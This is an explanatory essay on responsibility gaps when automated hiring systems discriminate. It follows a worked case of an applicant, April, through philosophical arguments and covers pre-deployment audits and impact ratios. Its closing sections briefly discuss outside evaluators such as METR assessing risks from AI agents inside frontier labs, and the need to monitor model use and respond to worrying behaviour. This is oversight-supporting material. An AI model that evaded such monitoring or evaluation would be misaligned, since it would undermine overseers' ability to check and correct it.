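# The responsibility gap in algorithmic decision-making, and whether auditing before deployment can close it

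## What is a responsibility gap in an automated decision?

A responsibility gap exists when a decision wrongs or harms someone and no one can appropriately be blamed for it, though it seems that someone should be. The idea appears in debates about governments, companies and other groups, and since 2004 in debates about computer systems whose workings people cannot follow. Organisations use such systems to screen job applicants, to look for cancer in medical images and to score how likely a convict is to reoffend. Some philosophers deny that responsibility gaps are real.

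*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) uses a hiring case with two versions. In one, Herbert, a human resources manager of sound mind, has to fill an important management post. He rejects April, a Black woman, because of her race and gender. April can resent him and tell him so, and she can also take legal action under anti-discrimination law, such as Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964.

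In the other version, Herbert's company has a fully automated system that screens, ranks and selects applicants. It ranks April last and rejects her. Her race and gender tipped the ranking, perhaps directly or perhaps through proxies, which are apparently neutral features, such as her postcode, hobbies or old university, that stand in for a protected characteristic. April has lost the same job for the same bad reason, but now it is hard to say whom she should blame. Herbert did not reject her. The developer, the firm that built the system, may not have known that it would treat her this way, and the same may be true of the deployer, the company that uses it. Blaming the software does not help either. Merel Noorman reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) that most philosophers agree present computers are not moral agents who could bear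 responsibility.

Comparing the two versions is close to a formal test. In *Responsibility Gaps*, Da Silva (2024) reports three conditions from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich: something with only minimal agency does a thing, no one is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would be. The minimal agency requirement excludes floods and landslides, which destroy homes without making anyone feel that a culprit is missing. Da Silva's own account is looser. He defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility theories can assign and how much people strongly intuit should be assigned. Gaps can therefore vary in size, and one may remain even if several people carry some blame for what happened to April.

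### Causing, blaming, answering, paying

A person can be responsible for April's rejection in several senses. The weakest is having caused it. When a software engineer calls a component responsible for a crash, she means only that the crash would not have happened had the component behaved differently. People can cause harm in this sense without deserving blame. Baum and colleagues give the example of someone who flips a switch to turn on the light and, through a freak combination of circumstances, electrocutes a neighbour.

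A person is blameworthy when they are a fitting target of blame or resentment. Much current thinking about blameworthiness goes back to the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who in 1962 tied resentment to the demand that others show us due regard. This connection explains why we excuse people for accidents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, someone who can show that an injury was entirely unforeseen has shown that they did not disregard the victim.

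Answerability means that others may demand reasons and a justification from a person, whether or not blame follows. April might reasonably demand an account of her ranking from the company even if nobody there did anything wrong. Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty. It can exist without fault, as when the law makes a car's registered keeper pay for damage that the car does.

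### Control and knowledge

Blame normally requires that a person meet both a control condition and an epistemic condition. The control condition is that they had enough influence over the outcome. The epistemic condition is that they knew, or were in a position to know, what they were doing and why it mattered morally. Philosophers dispute how much influence is enough. In one influential account, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that control requires responsiveness to reasons. A man under hypnosis, for example, would do the same thing whatever reasons there were against it, so he lacks the control that blame requires.

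The knowledge condition for responsibility has several parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes a case in which John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. On the usual view, John is directly to blame only if he was aware that he was starting the treadmill under her, that this was wrong (or at least of the features that made it wrong), that she might get hurt, and that he could have done something else. Philosophers disagree about whether he must have been aware of alternatives. But if John mistook the button for a light switch, he seems to have an excuse.

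Ignorance does not always excuse. Suppose John's employer gave him a booklet about the equipment and he threw it away unread. His ignorance is then his own fault, and he can be blamed for what happened to Mary's arm because he threw the booklet away. Philosophers call this indirect responsibility, which is for an outcome that results from an earlier fault, as distinct from direct responsibility for one's own decision. Some argue that John's throwing the booklet away can itself ground blame only if he realised it was wrong. If he did not, blame needs a still earlier fault, and the resulting regress threatens a good deal of everyday blame. Their critics reply that people can be directly to blame for things they were not aware of doing. Whether a developer who never thought of testing for bias is to blame may depend on which side is right.

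When Herbert rejects April out of prejudice, he meets both conditions. When the system rejects her, no person makes the decision or can influence it as it happens, so no one is directly responsible. Someone may still be indirectly responsible, such as a developer who skipped obvious tests or a manager who bought the system despite complaints about it. But that requires someone to have been at fault, and Baum and colleagues argue that there may be no such person. Even a thoroughly tested and generally reliable system can go wrong when the features of a case combine in an unusual way, and the developer, the accrediting agency and the deployer may all have lacked the relevant knowledge through no fault of their own.

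### Matthias's argument from learning machines

The name "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias's 2004 article *The responsibility gap*, which begins with how people already divide responsibility for ordinary machines. An operating manual specifies what a machine will do, and so transfers control of it from the manufacturer to the operator. The operator is then responsible for the results if the machine behaves as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. The rule applies even to a candle, whose "manual" is common knowledge, so someone who burns the house down with one is responsible unless the candle exploded.

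Sometimes nobody is responsible under this rule. In Matthias's example, a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. No one blames the technician, and society bears the loss. Matthias then supposes that the vehicle can learn. After each stretch of ground, it stores an image of the terrain with an estimate of how hard it was to cross, and it uses these records to steer. It falls into a hole again, but this time the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable and correctly implemented, and that the vehicle chose its route using data it collected only after landing.

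Laid out in steps, the argument is this:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. A learning system changes its own rules of behaviour while in use, in response to surroundings that no one can fully foresee.
3. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can therefore predict or control what it will do in a given case.
4. It would be unjust to hold either of them responsible for that behaviour.
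5. Society will not give such systems up, because simpler programs cannot do their work. So the gap stays open.

Most of the article defends the claim about lost control with a short history of programming. A programmer who writes every line of a program can explain and correct all of it. Expert systems, which reason from stored rules, give the programmer less control over the order in which things happen, but people can still inspect the rules. A neural network has no such rules, only a large matrix of numerical weights. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, removes the boundary between training and use. Matthias imagines a lift system in a ninety-floor tower that has to learn to keep cars waiting at floor 34 during a week-long conference and then unlearn the habit. Such a system must make mistakes to adapt, and one may strand an executive for half an hour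 before an important meeting. Matthias argues that statistics do not restore the manufacturer's control, because knowing that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance does not guarantee how a particular lift will perform.

April's case fits this argument only in part. Matthias's most striking examples are machines that keep learning after delivery. A hiring system might do that, but a developer can also freeze it after training, so that it stays the same as the version people tested. The point about unreadable weights still applies to a frozen system. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) go further, arguing in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that gaps can arise even with systems that do not learn at all.

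The step from "could not predict this" to "is not responsible for this" is also weak. Philosophers disagree about how specific foresight has to be. On a strict view, John is responsible for Mary's broken arm only if he believed that she might break it. On a looser view, it is enough that he believed someone might get hurt. A developer could not have foreseen that the system would put April last, but one who follows the field knows that hiring systems can be biased against Black women. If the looser view is right, not knowing about April in particular is little excuse, and the developer's responsibility depends on whether they took enough care over a risk they knew of. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that the lift's manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers.

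### Why people cannot see inside

Opacity keeps people from knowing what they must know to be blamed for a decision. Its most obvious source is trade secrecy. Judges in several US states have used risk scores in sentencing and parole decisions. In 2016 a civil society organisation analysed the scores of 7,000 defendants and reported apparent racial bias. Its investigation also showed that judges did not fully understand how the algorithm produced the scores, partly because it was proprietary.

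A system can be hard to understand because it is complex, even when nobody is keeping anything secret. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a car with an automated driving system. One company makes the car, another supplies its digital systems, and a third develops the machine learning. The data come partly from other people's driving, and public agencies set the standards and license the drivers. Each of these parties may understand only its own part.

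The learned representations inside a neural network are a harder obstacle. What the network has learned is spread across the strengths of its many connections, not stored as a list of facts or rules, so the people who built it cannot read it directly. They can run test cases and observe the outputs. Research on explainable AI aims to reduce this limitation by developing methods for making a system's outputs understandable.

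These sources of opacity do not excuse people equally. Whoever chose secrecy may be at fault for it. No one chose to make the weights unreadable, but someone did choose to use a system with unreadable weights to make hiring decisions.

### The problem of many hands

Organisations caused harms that were hard to blame on any one person long before machine learning. In 1980, Dennis Thompson described this as the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. The standard example in computing is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Noorman writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, inflated claims about reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports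 all played a part. Leveson and Turner, who analysed the accidents, concluded that it was hard to blame a single person.

Baum and colleagues point out that "hard to hold anyone responsible" can mean two things. One is that a responsible person exists but is difficult to find. Suppose an engineer at the firm that built April's system noticed the skewed rankings and kept quiet, and a chain of contractors makes her hard to identify. Better records would make it possible to find her.

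In other cases, even perfect records would not show who was responsible. Da Silva cites an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit. A three-member committee in an employee-owned firm is deciding whether to cut pay to fund new safety measures, and the cut goes through only if a majority votes yes on each of three issues. If each member votes no on a different issue and yes on the other two, every issue passes by two votes to one and the pay cut takes effect, though all three members were against it. An employee who feels wronged has no obvious person to blame, even though all the votes are on file.

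Only a case of this kind, where no one is to blame even when all the facts are known, is a responsibility gap in the strict sense. The case of the buried engineer is a failure of investigation. The two look the same to April, and companies can take advantage of that, since each of many contributors can easily blame another. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association (APA), the philosopher Trystan Goetze describes a situation in between. Several people may each meet the conditions to some degree, but their contributions are so diffuse that none of them bears more than a small share of the responsibility.

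### Four gaps, and the trouble with "accountability"

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that talk of a single gap runs different problems together. They distinguish four.

| Gap | What goes missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for a wrong | An avoidable crash of an automated car that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their own reasons and actions to others | A doctor who cannot tell a patient why she reached a diagnosis |
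| Public accountability | Public bodies' ability to explain their decisions to citizens | A government agency that relies on a private contractor's system |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of, or ability and will to meet, one's duty to prevent harm | Engineers or managers who look only at a product's technical benefits |

They argue that Matthias's gap is the culpability gap, which is the main subject from here on. The other gaps matter to April too. A manager who never asked whether a hiring system might discriminate lacks active responsibility, and this fault may be what makes him indirectly to blame. Da Silva doubts that the four gaps belong under one heading, because they have different causes and fixing one may not fix the others. For example, an explanation could satisfy the public's demand for reasons and still leave nobody to blame. *What responsibility gaps are and what they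 should be* (2025) goes further, calling the current concept defective and proposing to replace it with two narrower ones, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments.

Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, remarks that no two commentators on AI seem to use the word "accountability" in quite the same way. On one prominent view, only someone who is already responsible for a thing can be accountable for it. Helen Nissenbaum, an early writer on the ethics of computing, holds instead that people can be accountable for what their subordinate, pet or machine has done without being responsible for it. Inside organisations the word often means just that one party must report to another that gave it a task. *Responsibility and Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* reserves it for the rule-governed systems by which institutions reward or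 sanction conduct, as distinct from everyday praise and blame. The two papers that matter most for April's case also define it differently. For Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, accountability is a duty to explain, which is close to answerability. Baum and colleagues use the word for blameworthiness, so their "accountability gap" is largely what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the culpability gap.

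## Why does it matter whether anyone can be blamed?

Baum and colleagues give two reasons for wanting someone to be blameworthy when a system like the one that ranked April last goes wrong. The first concerns how people behave before the decision, and the second concerns what April is owed after it. Some philosophers find neither reason convincing and think responsibility gaps are harmless. A few think gaps are sometimes good.

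### Blame as an incentive

If Herbert is blameworthy for rejecting April, others may justly reproach and perhaps penalise him. He would rather avoid that, so he has a reason to consider her application carefully. Baum and colleagues expect this to produce better hiring decisions and less wrongdoing. As evidence, they cite a 2002 experiment by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, in which people put more money into a common pot when other members of the group could pay to fine those who gave little. This supports the general idea that penalties change behaviour, but the experiment tested fines rather than blame, and nobody was using an automated system.

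Baum and colleagues argue that the prospect of blame won't always give whoever built or bought the system a reason to take care. If no one could have foreseen the discrimination, no one further up the chain is to blame for it either. And if only the developer is to blame, the many companies that use the system can apply it carelessly for as long as it stays on the market.

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) argues that this worry rests on a mistake about when gaps arise. He imagines an engineer who builds a vehicle whose behaviour she cannot predict and sends it out without trying to reduce the risks, and it injures bystanders. She is plainly to blame, however autonomous the vehicle is, because she took no care. Königs concludes that gaps can arise only when the harm is not due to carelessness or malice. He argues that careless people therefore remain justly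 exposed to all three deterrents he considers: blame, a moral duty to pay for the damage, and punishment.

This answers much of what Baum and colleagues say about careless users, since a company that applies a hiring system carelessly is at fault and its managers have something to fear. But Königs does not discuss how full automation removes the reason to be careful about each applicant, even though people still have a reason to be careful about the system as a whole. When Herbert made the decision, the prospect of blame gave him a reason to read April's file. Once the system decides, nobody reads it, and if the company took due care in choosing the system, nobody is at fault for not reading it.

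Königs also admits that it is hard to say how much care a new and unpredictable technology requires. He expects people to blame some developers and users too much and others too little. A manager who expects to escape blame for carelessness has less incentive to take care than the theory suggests.

### How people behave when a machine does it

Königs is concerned with the blame that people may justly face, but experiments on delegation give some reason to doubt that people act as if they will face it. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people saw the result of a die roll and earned more for reporting a higher number, so they could make money by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the number themselves, and about 75% were when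 they had to give a machine explicit rules for what to report. When they only had to set the machine a goal on a scale from accuracy to profit, between 12% and 16% were honest.

This experiment had no responsibility gap. Someone who sets a machine to maximise profit, knowing that it will lie, is to blame for the lies, and Königs could agree. But people behaved much worse even though they were still to blame, which is a problem for his view. Setting a vague goal let them profit from lying without explicitly telling the machine to lie. The result may not carry over well to hiring, though. The participants cheated on purpose and for money, whereas a company gains nothing by turning down a good manager because she is Black. The worry in April's case is mostly about neglect, which the die-roll task does not measure.

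The prospect of blame also deters a company less if outsiders are slower to blame it. *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies of gender discrimination in hiring, whose participants included technology workers. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, and less likely to hold the company responsible. The main reason was that they did not think of the algorithm as prejudiced. Companies also got less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality than when employees did. The participants were not the people discriminated against, so the studies reveal little about how April would feel. But they suggest that a company that automates its hiring can expect a milder public reaction if it discriminates, whether or not it deserves one.

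### April and the disaster victim

Baum and colleagues' second argument is about justice. They compare April with Berta, whom a natural disaster has harmed. If no one is to blame for April's rejection, her situation is morally equivalent to Berta's. Baum and colleagues find this hard to accept, because many people helped build and use the hiring system, while no one caused the disaster. April should be able to direct her anger at someone who can admit the wrong, apologise and make amends.

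Baum and colleagues think that if a person loses a job because of her race and gender, it would help for someone to be answerable to her, giving the reasons for the decision and expressing regret. But they think she should also be able to resent somebody for the loss and call for sanctions.

The comparison with Berta shows that the two cases differ, but not that anyone is to blame in April's. If everyone involved took due care, nobody is to blame, even if April wants someone to be. The argument works better as advice that organisations should arrange important decisions so that someone is to blame if a decision wrongs a person. Königs finds even this odd, and asks why anyone should want more blameworthiness in the world just to satisfy people's desire to blame. April would presumably prefer an employer that did not discriminate to one that discriminated but had someone she could blame. Baum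 and colleagues can answer that the relevant comparison is between two cases in which she has already lost the job for a bad reason, and that she is better off in the one where somebody can own up to it. But that answer assumes that having a human decide does not make discrimination more likely.

Königs also considers the philosopher Robert Sparrow's argument about respect and autonomous weapons. Sparrow thinks that killing enemies when no one can bear responsibility for their deaths treats them like vermin. Königs replies that an army can show respect in other ways, such as by putting up monuments, and above all by doing everything it can to avoid killing civilians. He thinks the same reply works outside war. The company April applied to could show her respect by working to reduce bias, and by reopening her application when it learns what happened. That would matter a good deal to her, arguably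 more than having someone to blame.

Demirtas (2025) calls the gap "not new, inevitable, unproblematic" in the title of his article. He compares someone using AI to a soldier shooting an arrow into a war zone. If the soldier took all reasonable precautions and the arrow still kills someone, she is not responsible for the death. People have always lived with harms like this, and any risky activity will produce some of them however careful everyone is.

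Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that an arrow does not choose its direction. He thinks a better comparison is the cartoon revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, which is loaded with little cowboys who might head off wherever they like. That may suit the kind of machine Champagne has in mind, a robot with something like free will, but the software that scored April's application is much closer to the arrow. The arrow comparison is weak in her case for a different reason, which is that a stray arrow does not hit its victim because of her race, while the system ranked April last because of hers. When a person does that, it normally expresses contempt or indifference, which is why her case seems to call for a culprit when the soldier's does not. That impression may be misleading, because the system felt no contempt or indifference.

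Champagne also argues that a responsibility gap, like a calamity, is a problem by definition, so it makes no sense to accept that gaps exist and not be troubled by them. This is largely a dispute about words. Königs defines a gap as a case where no one is responsible because of the system's autonomy, which leaves open whether anyone should mind. He grants that other philosophers count a case as a gap only if it would be appropriate to hold someone responsible. If their definition is right, he says, his claim is that there are no responsibility gaps. Kiener (2025) also rejects the idea of a gap, but because he thinks AI brings an abundance of responsibility. None of these arguments settles whether April has lost something that matters.

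### Reasons to welcome a gap

Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023), in *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, argue that gaps have some moral value because being responsible for a wrong is bad for the wrongdoer. Wrongdoers may feel guilty or lose friends or jobs, but Munch and colleagues think being responsible is bad for them even without such consequences. They imagine a parent whose daughter, Anna, has been in a fight with Dora. One attacked and the other defended herself, and no one will ever find out which was which. The parent should still hope that Anna was not the attacker. If that is right, doing wrong makes a person's life go worse even if nobody knows.

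Suppose that a government has to choose between officials and an AI system to decide who gets financial aid. They are equally accurate and make the same kinds of mistake, so the same number of people will wrongly be denied aid. One reason to choose the system is that some officials would become wrongdoers if they made the decisions, and none would if the system did.

Automation also takes away people's chance to do right. Munch and colleagues argue that this doesn't cancel the benefit, because avoiding wrongdoing counts for more than doing right. In their example, one person screens two job applications and judges both correctly. Another screens four, judges three correctly and rejects the fourth candidate out of racial prejudice. If a right decision is worth +10 and a wrong one −10, both screeners score +20, yet it seems better to be the first.

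Munch and colleagues also describe two human resources workers, Smith and Jones, who reject Black applicants because of their skin colour. Smith enjoys it and Jones does it out of habit. Munch and colleagues think that replacing them with an AI system would be good for Smith and Jones themselves, even if it created a responsibility gap. The example is persuasive partly because removing two racists would probably help the applicants too. To isolate the benefit to the wrongdoers, we have to imagine a system that rejects the same people on the same grounds. April then loses the job whether Herbert or the system decides, and the only gain is that Herbert has not wronged her. That may be a real gain for Herbert, but it seems a poor reason for leaving April with no one to hold to account. Munch and colleagues claim only that there is some reason to welcome gaps, and that this is compatible with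 avoiding most of them in practice.

John Danaher defends responsibility gaps in tragic choices, where a person must break one obligation to keep another. Such choices are a psychological burden, and Danaher thinks handing them to machines can relieve it. *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) gives the example of a hospital that can treat only one of two patients and follows an AI tool's recommendation. One patient will go untreated whoever decides. In April's case, the employer has to disappoint most of the applicants for its one post, but no obligation requires it to reject anyone because of her race.

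A more serious reason for tolerating a gap is that the automated system may be better than a human. Baum and colleagues accept this for some self-driving cars, where a human would not have time to take over. They also accept gaps when little is at stake, as with film recommendations. Neither exception covers hiring, where there is time to think and a person's career may depend on the result. But they also imagine a hiring system that is the least biased anyone could build, and far less biased than a human manager, yet still treats a few applicants unfairly, such as Black queer women from poor backgrounds. Putting Herbert back in charge would give each victim someone to blame, but more people might suffer discrimination. If so, the justice argument alone does not seem enough to justify the switch.

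### When should someone fill the gap?

Da Silva rejects the idea that every gap needs filling, and also the idea that people should avoid everything that might produce one. By filling a gap he means that someone who is not fully responsible for a harm does what a responsible person would have had to do, such as apologise or pay compensation. He thinks this is appropriate when six conditions hold:

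1. There is a threat of more than trivial harm. An AI pricing tool that occasionally overcharges people a dollar for a film does not qualify.
2. The gap is unavoidable, or there are good reasons to let it arise, such as the lives that a cancer-detection tool would save.
3. Someone is able to address the harm.
4. Addressing it serves one of the purposes of holding people responsible, such as compensation, apology or justified blame.
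5. There is a reason to call on a particular person or organisation.
6. No acceptable alternative would serve the same purpose.

April's loss is not trivial, and the company could do something about it. It is less clear whether the gap was worth allowing. The company could have left the decision to Herbert, so it can justify automating the decision only if doing so has some benefit. Da Silva adds that a gap can no longer be avoided once it has arisen, but the other conditions still help to decide what to do.

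Da Silva's fourth condition also limits the incentive argument. Holding someone responsible for April's rejection might make people more careful next time, but he does not count that extra care as a reason to fill the gap, because it does nothing about the wrong already done. Incentives are at most a reason to prevent gaps.

The requirement to find a suitable person is meant to rule out scapegoats. In one of Da Silva's examples, separate teams build parts of a medical AI tool, and the licensing rules require them to name someone who will be responsible for its errors. A lottery picks one team to choose, and the team votes for its least popular member, who did little of the work. Naming Herbert just because he runs the personnel office would be unfair in much the same way. The company is a better candidate, since it chose the system and has the money to compensate April. If she needs only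 money, a no-fault compensation scheme could meet Da Silva's last condition and make it unnecessary to hold anyone responsible. But it would not give her anyone who admits to having wronged her.

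## What does an audit before deployment check, and what does it leave behind?

Whether anyone is to blame for April's rejection depends largely on whether the people who built and bought the system took enough care. One way to take care is a pre-deployment audit, which checks the system, its data and its documentation against stated criteria before anyone uses it on real applicants. Ordinary quality testing is not a substitute. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) gives the example of a power plant that generates electricity reliably but still pollutes. Likewise, a hiring system can run without errors and accurately predict whom past managers would have chosen, yet still reject people because of their race.

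Raji, then a fellow at the Partnership on AI, and eight co-authors at Google devised a procedure that developers can use to audit their own products. It borrows from aviation, medical devices and finance, and they call it "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical". They illustrate it with an imaginary consultancy that has two clients. One wants software that screens for child abuse, and the other wants photo booths that take a picture when the customer smiles. A hiring system is more like the child abuse tool, because a mistake can do someone serious harm.

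### Five stages of an internal audit

| Stage | Product team supplies | Auditors produce |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Product requirements, statement of ethical principles | Ethical review, social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Existing design records, interviews | Map of the people involved, map of the system, interview notes, first list of possible failures |
| Artifact collection | Model card, datasheet | Checklist of required documents |
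| Testing | Access to the system | Test results, chart of ethical risks |
| Reflection | Its share of a joint plan for fixing problems | The rest of that plan, design history file, summary report |

During scoping, the auditors ask what the system is for, whom it will affect and how badly it could hurt them, and they look at how similar products have gone wrong. They do little work on the system itself at this stage. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalised groups to take part, because developers may not notice their own assumptions. In April's case, someone might ask what an employer can learn about a manager from her postcode, apart from a rough idea of her race.

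Mapping consists mostly of interviews, in which the auditors find out who built which part. They also begin a "failure modes and effects analysis", a list of the ways the product could foreseeably fail. They need to talk to people because decisions that are reasonable separately can combine badly. Suppose one engineer trains the hiring system on the careers of past managers, nearly all of them white, and another adds postcodes to estimate commuting times. Neither may realise that the system can now use postcodes to favour applicants who resemble the past managers. The map of who did what also gives later investigators a list of people to question, which would help them find an engineer who noticed skewed rankings and kept quiet.

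The auditors then collect the documents the product team should already have written. A model card describes how the team built a model, what it is for and how it performs for different groups. A datasheet describes where the data came from. If either document is missing, the auditors can write it themselves or make the team write it. For the photo booths, the datasheet shows that the training photographs are fairly balanced between women and men, but that 78% of the people in them are 45 or younger. A datasheet for the hiring system might show that the system learned from data on very few Black women, in which case the developer has little evidence about how well it judges them.

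In the testing stage, the auditors try to provoke the failures on their list. For the child abuse tool, Raji and colleagues suggest varying details that correlate with race or poverty to see whether the model has learned biased associations. Auditors of the hiring system could submit pairs of applications that differ only in postcode, hobbies or university. If one version regularly ranks lower, they have probably found a proxy. The auditors then rate each risk as high, medium or low, according to how likely the failure is and how much harm it would do.

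In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the principles from the first stage. They agree on repairs with the engineers, and the company's leaders decide whether to launch. Company X might approve the photo booths after retraining the model on more varied faces, but it might cancel the child abuse tool. The auditors also put all the paperwork in a design history file, so that others can later reconstruct the key decisions. Raji and colleagues do not say how bad a result has to be to stop a launch. They ask how close to equal a system's performance must be across groups, but leave the answer to future standards.

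### What an impact ratio shows

Auditors of hiring systems often use a threshold that is much older than machine learning. Suppose they put 1,000 men's applications and 1,000 women's through the system, and it shortlists 200 of the men and 170 of the women. The selection rates are 0.20 and 0.17. The impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher one:

0.17 / 0.20 = 0.85

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from guidelines that US agencies issued in 1978, a ratio below 0.80 is evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. The system therefore passes, and it would still pass if it shortlisted only 160 of the women.

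A pass means that, in this sample, the system shortlisted women at no less than four-fifths of the rate for men. A system can pass without treating women and men equally, and this one would have shortlisted another 30 women if it had selected them at the men's rate.

The ratio also does not depend on whether the system chose the right people. If 200 of the men and 170 of the women are well qualified, and the system shortlists exactly those people, its choices are perfect and the ratio is 0.85. If 200 of the men and 250 of the women are well qualified, and the system shortlists all the qualified men but only 170 of the qualified women, it wrongly turns away 80 women and the ratio is still 0.85. To tell these cases apart, the auditors need a measure of who is qualified, and past hiring decisions are a poor one if the managers who made them were biased.

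The measured ratio also depends on chance. With samples of this size, a standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.71 to 1.02, so the real ratio could be below the threshold, or there could be no real difference between the sexes. With ten times as many applications and the same rates, the interval would be roughly 0.80 to 0.90. The system would still pass, even though the auditors could then be fairly sure that it favours men.

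April can learn little from any of this. A comparison of men with women leaves out race, and even separate figures for each race could hide how the system treats Black women. The ratio is also based only on who reached the shortlist, so it can't explain why the system put a particular applicant last. The paired applications from the testing stage are more relevant to her complaint, because they can show that changing one detail changes a person's rank.

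### Who audits, and what they can see

Auditors differ widely in how independent they are of the organisation whose system they examine. Internal auditors work for it, commissioned auditors are outsiders it pays, and independent auditors neither work for it nor take its money.

Internal auditors usually see the most. They can open the training data, find a column of postcodes, for example, and question the engineer who added it. But they work for the same company as the people they are checking, and Raji and colleagues warn that such audits can become a way to manage the company's reputation.

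Independent auditors have less reason to go easy on the company, but often they can only test the finished system by giving it inputs and examining the outputs. Even so, one outside audit of commercial face analysis software found that error rates were far higher for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. An outsider who could submit applications to April's system might discover that certain postcodes lower a person's rank, but not whether anyone at the developer knew, which is what matters for deciding whether anyone is to blame. Outside audits also tend to come after release, when the system may already have harmed people.

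A commissioned auditor's contract determines what the auditor sees. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, hired the consulting firm Accenture to test its models and safeguards. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Accenture is also a major customer, already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic would prefer the money to come from a shared fund or from governments, but no such funding exists yet. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed independence among evaluators' needs and said that evaluators should not own equity in the company they evaluate.

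A hiring system is harder to audit when its developer builds it on a general-purpose model that another company trained, such as Claude. Even the developer's internal auditors are outsiders to that model. They can test how it ranks applicants, but they may have no way to inspect the data it learned from.

### The system and the people who use it

A developer can test its hiring system thoroughly without knowing how Herbert's company will use it. The company might use the system for a job unlike any in the tests, or reject everyone below the top ten without reading their applications. Someone also has to audit how the company uses the system.

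Forensic laboratories in the United States already divide the work in this way. They use software to estimate whether a suspect's DNA is in a sample from a crime scene, and the results depend partly on the analyst's judgments, such as how many people seem to have contributed to the sample. The developer tests the software first. Each laboratory must then test it again before using it in real cases, partly to establish which kinds of sample it works acceptably on. In at least two cases, federal courts have excluded results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory had tested. An employer could similarly use a hiring system only for the kinds of job for which it had checked the rankings.

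In practice, the laboratories' audits fall short. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) compared five audit reports with ASB 018, the standard that governs them. All five could count as compliant, but they mostly measured the software's performance and paid little attention to the people and equipment around it. The reports did not use the errors they found to set limits on the software's use, and they left out details that an outsider would need to check their claims. Jin and colleagues blame the wording of the standard, which often requires a laboratory only to "consider" or "address" something. Five reports are a small sample, and a laboratory may have done more than it wrote down. But a judge who sees the claim of compliance may take it as a sign that the evidence is sound, an effect researchers call "audit washing".

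Evaluators of general-purpose models also see a need to look beyond the model. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, said in October 2026 that testing only a model may miss the effect of the software around it. She added that better surrounding software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for examining the organisation too, since many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors all its uses of a model and how it responds to worrying behaviour. Apollo hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument also applies to an employer that never looks at the applicants its system rejects.

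### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside evaluators of the most advanced models often saw only the final version, shortly before release. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models, so that it could assess the risks from AI agents working inside the companies.

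A separate review shows why auditors need to see the evidence as well as the conclusion. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed, but only because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests. It found Anthropic's argument inadequate, which had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". An audit could likewise be right to pass a hiring system even though the developer's evidence does not support that verdict.

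On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools. Anthropic compares them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove information in certain sensitive categories, and it decides what falls into those categories.

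The first results show how much that power matters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose that evidence had been removed, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. When a British House of Commons committee asked about the missing material, Anthropic declined to provide it. White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Ireland business, replied that the information could help rival developers, and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". From a report like this, April would know that an outsider had seen the evidence, but she could not check it herself.

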